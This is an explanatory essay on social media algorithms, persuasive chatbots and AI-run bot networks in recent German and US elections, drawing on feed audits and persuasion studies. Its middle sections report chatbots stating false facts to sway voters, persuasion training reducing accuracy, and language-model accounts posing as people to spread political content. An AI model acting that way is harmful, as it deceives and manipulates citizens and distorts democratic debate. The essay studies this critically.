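A team at the University of Potsdam set up test accounts that imitated young users on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X and recorded the videos that appeared between 22 January and election day. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Demokratie im Feed* (2025), they collected 2.6 million videos, of which 120,605, or less than 5 percent, were about politics or parties. Across the platforms as a whole, the hashtag #afd reached the feeds by far the fastest.

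However, the AfD's own videos didn't necessarily appear first. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Democracy in the feed* explains that the team identified political posts by their hashtags and included posts from media outlets, civil society groups and private individuals. A video attacking the AfD would therefore also count if it carried the party's hashtag. For TikTok and X, the team also compared the videos official party accounts uploaded with those that appeared in the feeds, which is a better test of amplification.

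Different measures of a party's online strength can easily produce different results. A hashtag count measures how much people post about a party, whether they support it or not. A follower count shows how many accounts have chosen to receive its posts, but includes bots and people who no longer look at them. A feed audit records what the platform showed to test accounts with a particular history. If a thousand critics each tag one video #afd, the hashtag count rises by a thousand, but the party may gain no followers, and the audit records only the videos the algorithm recommends to the test accounts.

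Ordinary users contributed more to the AfD's visibility on TikTok than the party itself did, according to a hashtag study from May 2026 reported in University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election*. The Greens were almost absent from TikTok and concentrated on Instagram, so a study of TikTok alone understates their presence. The SPD posted the most videos, but the AfD led in engagement, with 171 million plays, according to Polaris' *Love, Loathing, and Loyalty* (2026). The Potsdam study, as summarised in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Digitalisiert, politisiert, polarisiert*, attributes part of the AfD's dominance to its early start on these platforms and its heavy use of them. Other parties could copy that without any change to the algorithm.

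### Can reach decide an election?

Roland Verwiebe, a professor at Potsdam who helps to coordinate research on parties' TikTok activity, said that the AfD's success on TikTok had "very likely" contributed to its record results in two state elections in September 2024, according to DW's *TikTok likely helped far right in German elections* (2024). The AfD was the strongest party among voters aged 18 to 24, many of whom use TikTok. The Potsdam study of the federal election also found that young people's votes reflected the parties' strength on social media.

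But a party that is already popular with young people will also get more views from them. *Mit TiKTok zum Wahlerfolg* (Gattermann and Tulin, 2025) found that people who used TikTok were more likely to vote for the AfD in 2024, but found no causal link. Before the state election in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September 2026, the AfD's leading candidate was by far the most visible politician from the state on TikTok. *AfD ist Partei mit größter Sichtbarkeit auf TikTok* (Baack, 2026) reported this from another Potsdam study. But his party was also up to 20 points ahead of the CDU in the polls, according to Humprecht and colleagues, and would probably have attracted a lot of attention on any platform.

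The federal election offers a rough test of Musk's influence. The conservatives led the AfD by about 8 points in conventional polls when the X audit came out, and by 7.7 points on election day. A month of heavy over-representation on X had not visibly changed the gap, although nobody knows what would have happened without it. Most German voters don't use X, so even a large effect on its users could be too small to see in the overall result.

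Andreas Jungherr, a political scientist at the University of Bamberg, told DW that scientists should not dismiss the influence of social networks on elections, but must look closely at how the campaign was conducted. By this standard, there is no good evidence that social media decided either election. The audits record what test accounts saw, so they don't measure any effect on how people voted.

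Pfeffer held a similar view in 2017, that bots could not decide an election but false stories could affect votes. He and his colleagues go further in the 2026 book, where they write that the platforms' algorithms direct the flow of information and thereby determine what knowledge people base their opinions on and, "consequently, political decisions". A study of one campaign can neither prove nor refute such a general claim about the power of platforms. Jungherr could accept it if it means that algorithms influence what voters know, but if it means that they determine how people vote, it needs evidence that neither Pfeffer's Twitter study nor the German audits provide.

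## Generative AI, chatbots and the power of technology companies

A recommendation algorithm chooses among existing posts. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, can also write posts, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT writes for one reader at a time. Pfeffer discussed what this means for democracy in his 2024 lecture *De-Generative Democracy* and, with two co-authors, in the 2026 book. He worries more about who controls the systems than about individual fakes.

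### The argument of "De-Generative Democracy"

Pfeffer begins by contrasting engineering with politics. Engineers can adjust billions of variables to improve a single score, while Western societies have to keep rebalancing a small number of principles, such as freedom and equality, that sometimes conflict. In his words, "the process is the solution". On this view, a machine that made good decisions could still harm democracy if citizens no longer took part in making them.

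That process requires participation, deliberation and self-determination, and he sees all three under pressure. Online abuse discourages participation. He quotes a female member of the European Parliament who could cope with the messages she received, but feared that thousands of girls would read them and decide to stay out of politics. Deliberation suffers because there is too much information for anyone to read, so someone has to filter it, and citizens don't know who does so or by what criteria. As for self-determination, a handful of companies control the algorithms that already recommend where to go and whom to meet, and the language models that Pfeffer expected would soon write a large share of texts.

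Pfeffer calls the danger in filtering "hypernudging". A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. The legal scholar Karen Yeung used "hypernudge" in 2017 for nudges that software keeps adjusting to each person's data. Pfeffer means highly individualised realities that steer people's thinking and behaviour towards hidden interests. For example, a voter worried about rent and another worried about crime might ask a chatbot about the same party and receive very different accounts. Opponents can't answer these private conversations as they could a campaign poster, which looks the same to everyone.

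He takes the term "rule of tech" from another legal scholar, Giovanni De Gregorio. An algorithm that shows some posts and suppresses others in effect applies rules to millions of people, but no parliament passed these rules and users can't read them. The rule of law, by contrast, requires published rules and decisions that people can contest. The contrast is slightly overstated for Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for removing a post and to handle complaints. It fits everyday ranking better, since nobody receives a notice explaining why the algorithm ranked someone else's post higher.

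A common answer to such worries is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the machine suggests. Pfeffer objects that this person has little reason to disagree. People will blame an official who overrules a correct suggestion, but probably nobody will be held responsible if the official follows a wrong one. Following the machine is therefore safer, even for an official who has doubts. This is an argument about incentives rather than a finding, and an employer could weaken the incentive to defer by holding staff equally responsible for both mistakes.

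Pfeffer also doubts that labels on AI-generated text are enough. If people think that AI reasons better than humans, a label might even make them trust the text more. In 2017 he counted open algorithms among his remedies, but by 2024 he no longer thought transparency was enough.

### Do people follow a chatbot's advice?

His evidence on labels comes from an experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They then showed 767 Americans one answer each before asking them about a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless someone sacrificed one. Some participants were told that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others believed it came from a human adviser. Both groups' judgments shifted towards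 the advice, although 80 percent said they would have judged the same way without it.

The experiment supports Pfeffer on labels, but few people have firm views about the trolley problem. A voter who has supported one party for twenty years may be much harder to persuade. Two large studies from 2025 tested political persuasion directly.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The conversations took place roughly two months before the 2024 election, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of campaign advertisements measured in earlier research. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on Harris supporters. In similar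 experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

These shifts in points do not necessarily change votes. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump. The participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot, while a voter at home can close the chat. Still, the chatbots clearly influenced people who knew they were talking to an AI, mainly by offering facts and evidence. Some of the supposed facts were false, especially when the chatbots argued for right-wing candidates.

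*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, examines what makes a chatbot persuasive. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions by up to 27 percent. The most persuasive combination shifted opinions by about 16 points on average. In the conversations that the team followed up, more than a third of the effect remained after a month. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

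Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point on average, which weakens the case for hypernudging. Salvi and colleagues found a different result in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), an experiment in which 900 people took part in short online debates. When GPT-4 was given facts such as its opponent's age and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive side in 64 percent of the debates that had a clear winner. Without this information, it did no better than humans. Personal data may therefore help in some settings, but a model can be highly persuasive without them.

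These results make control of chatbots more important to Pfeffer's argument than personalisation. Whoever trains a widely used chatbot could make it favour one side in millions of conversations, using much the same arguments with everyone. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a small, freely available model could be as persuasive as a leading commercial one after training in persuasion. Limiting the power of the large companies would therefore not stop a party or foreign government from building its own persuasive chatbot.

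### AI-made content in the two campaigns

Pfeffer did not analyse AI-generated content from either campaign in the lecture or in the book's chapter on the public sphere. The cases others documented can therefore test only his general prediction about AI-written texts.

Elise Thomas, who researches online influence operations, found a network of AI-written accounts supporting Trump on X, according to DW's *AI-driven bot network tried to help Trump win US election* (2024). She first identified several dozen accounts and later found more. Some had exposed themselves by posting that they were AI assistants developed by OpenAI. Others argued with themselves, and one contradicted Elon Musk's false claims about election fraud. A few accounts with more elaborate personas, apparently active since late June, published posts that the others amplified.

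Thomas thought that a single person could have run the network, since nobody seemed to be reading the posts before they went out. She did not know who was behind it and saw little sign that it was influencing anyone. Researchers at Clemson University found another network of at least 686 accounts that used language models to reply to real users. Such figures are minimums, because a better-made account would not be so easily recognizable as a chatbot.

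To attract attention in the German campaign, some operators created fake influencers who looked like attractive women and used them to spread right-wing disinformation, according to *Interview with DW*, a note by the research group XplaiNLP on a fact check by the broadcaster. This could work better than a crowd of anonymous accounts, because followers may come to trust a person they see regularly. The note has no follower figures. Synthetic images also appeared in ordinary political advertising, the subject of *A new face of political advertising?* (2025), so using AI in a campaign does not by itself show deception.

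Counts from 2024 suggest that AI produced only a small part of election misinformation. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation on elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of political AI content from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases and judged that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

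However, fact-checkers mostly examine individual claims, pictures and videos. They would probably miss hundreds of accounts posting ordinary opinions, as Thomas's network did, and they don't see private conversations with chatbots. The counts also predate the German election, and observers disagree about how important disinformation of any kind was there. *Disinformation as a threat to democratic elections* (Van Berkum, 2025) describes the campaign as increasingly marked by targeted disinformation, whereas the Science Media Center moderator called disinformation a side issue.

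### "The Open Future and Its Enemies"

Pfeffer wrote the 2026 book with the journalist Matthias Pfeffer (no relation) and Paul Nemitz, a lawyer who led the European Commission's work on its data protection law. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies, which is close to Europe's social democrats, published it with money from the European Parliament. Some passages, including those on balancing principles and the rule of tech, closely follow the 2024 lecture.

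The central thesis is that people shape the future through imagination and public debate, so nobody can calculate it in advance. AI systems learn from past data, and Pfeffer and colleagues argue that anyone who leaves more and more decisions to these systems misunderstands the technology and puts freedom at risk.

Pfeffer and colleagues think an alliance of very rich companies and very powerful states would be enough to create an "AI dictatorship", even if no machine seizes power. The companies would supply surveillance, profiles of individuals and control over information, and autocrats would use these to prevent opposition. The researchers see China as an existing example and the alliance between Trump and the technology companies as a step in the same direction.

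They support their warning about power with technical arguments of uneven quality. They expected language models to level off, but progress has since accelerated. They also rely on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. They infer from this that a machine more intelligent than humans would also make more mistakes. This doesn't follow, because Turing's result rules out a perfect method for one very general problem, and a machine can still make fewer mistakes than people at a particular task. The warning doesn't depend on these arguments, and more capable systems would make it more urgent.

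#### Elections and the public sphere

The book's main point about elections is that people form opinions before they vote. Pfeffer and colleagues describe three stages: information comes in, someone selects and weighs it, and the public and politicians receive the result. Editors once did much of the selecting and weighing, and readers could at least see which newspaper they were reading. On platforms, this selection is largely hidden. AI agents, which can plan and act for a user, could go further by giving each person only the information that suits their profile and the operator's interests.

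In November 2025, a YouTube manager doubted that YouTube had power over public opinion, because its algorithm shows different people different things. The three reply that this is the problem, since citizens who see only personalised "partial truths" lose the common ground they need to decide anything together. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns the power to fragment public debate, which is different from the power to favour a party. A platform can do either without the other, so a regulator would need different evidence for each.

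Pfeffer and colleagues are equally sceptical of AI as a mediator. Google DeepMind built a "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which turns a group's opinions into a statement that its members can support. In experiments published in *Science* in 2024, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Pfeffer and colleagues object that agreement has democratic value only if people have tried to see each other's point of view and are willing to change their minds. Habermas himself made a similar objection. Approval ratings can't show whether participants met these conditions, but the objection doesn't rule out using a machine's draft to start a discussion among people.

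#### Laws and public infrastructure

Beyond labels, Pfeffer and colleagues want independent checks on AI before it enters the market, as with new cars, and a legal duty to build protection for fundamental rights and democracy into AI and platforms from the start. Platforms would be liable for the content they distribute, as news organisations are. Regulators would ban comprehensive personality profiles and could act against dominant companies before they abused their position. The proposals would also put competition, consumer protection, data protection and the control of AI under one independent authority.

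They also call for public investment, because rules alone would leave Europe dependent on American services. One project is a European news platform that would automatically translate journalism from every member state and have no editorial office of its own. Another is Eurosky, an infrastructure for social networks that uses the same open protocol as Bluesky, a rival to X. An open protocol lets competing services connect to each other, so users can leave one without losing their contacts. Matthias Pfeffer, one of the authors, has a stake in the news platform because he founded the organisation that developed it. Public funding would not guarantee an audience, since people would have to prefer the new services to the ones they already use.

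In *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Nemitz and asked whether the book was a "doomer book". Nemitz denied it, saying that an open future is a reason to take part in politics. Hendrix also asked how much evidence lawmakers should need before they regulate such a fast-moving technology. The book's answer is the precautionary principle, under which a serious possible harm can justify action before anyone has proved it.

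Pfeffer and colleagues want the law to require operators to shut down AI systems that flood public debate with fake news, lies, and illegal or aggressive statements. They argue that machines have no right to free expression. But this remedy also calls for precaution, because the people who use AI to write their posts do have that right, and a government could easily call its critics' posts aggressive.

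The proposed single authority carries a similar risk. They model it on the US Federal Trade Commission and note that the Trump administration is trying to restrict the commission's independence. They want the law to guarantee the new authority's independence, but a government that controlled parliament could change that law. Open protocols and many separate providers offer better protection against such a government, because it would have no single company or office to take over.
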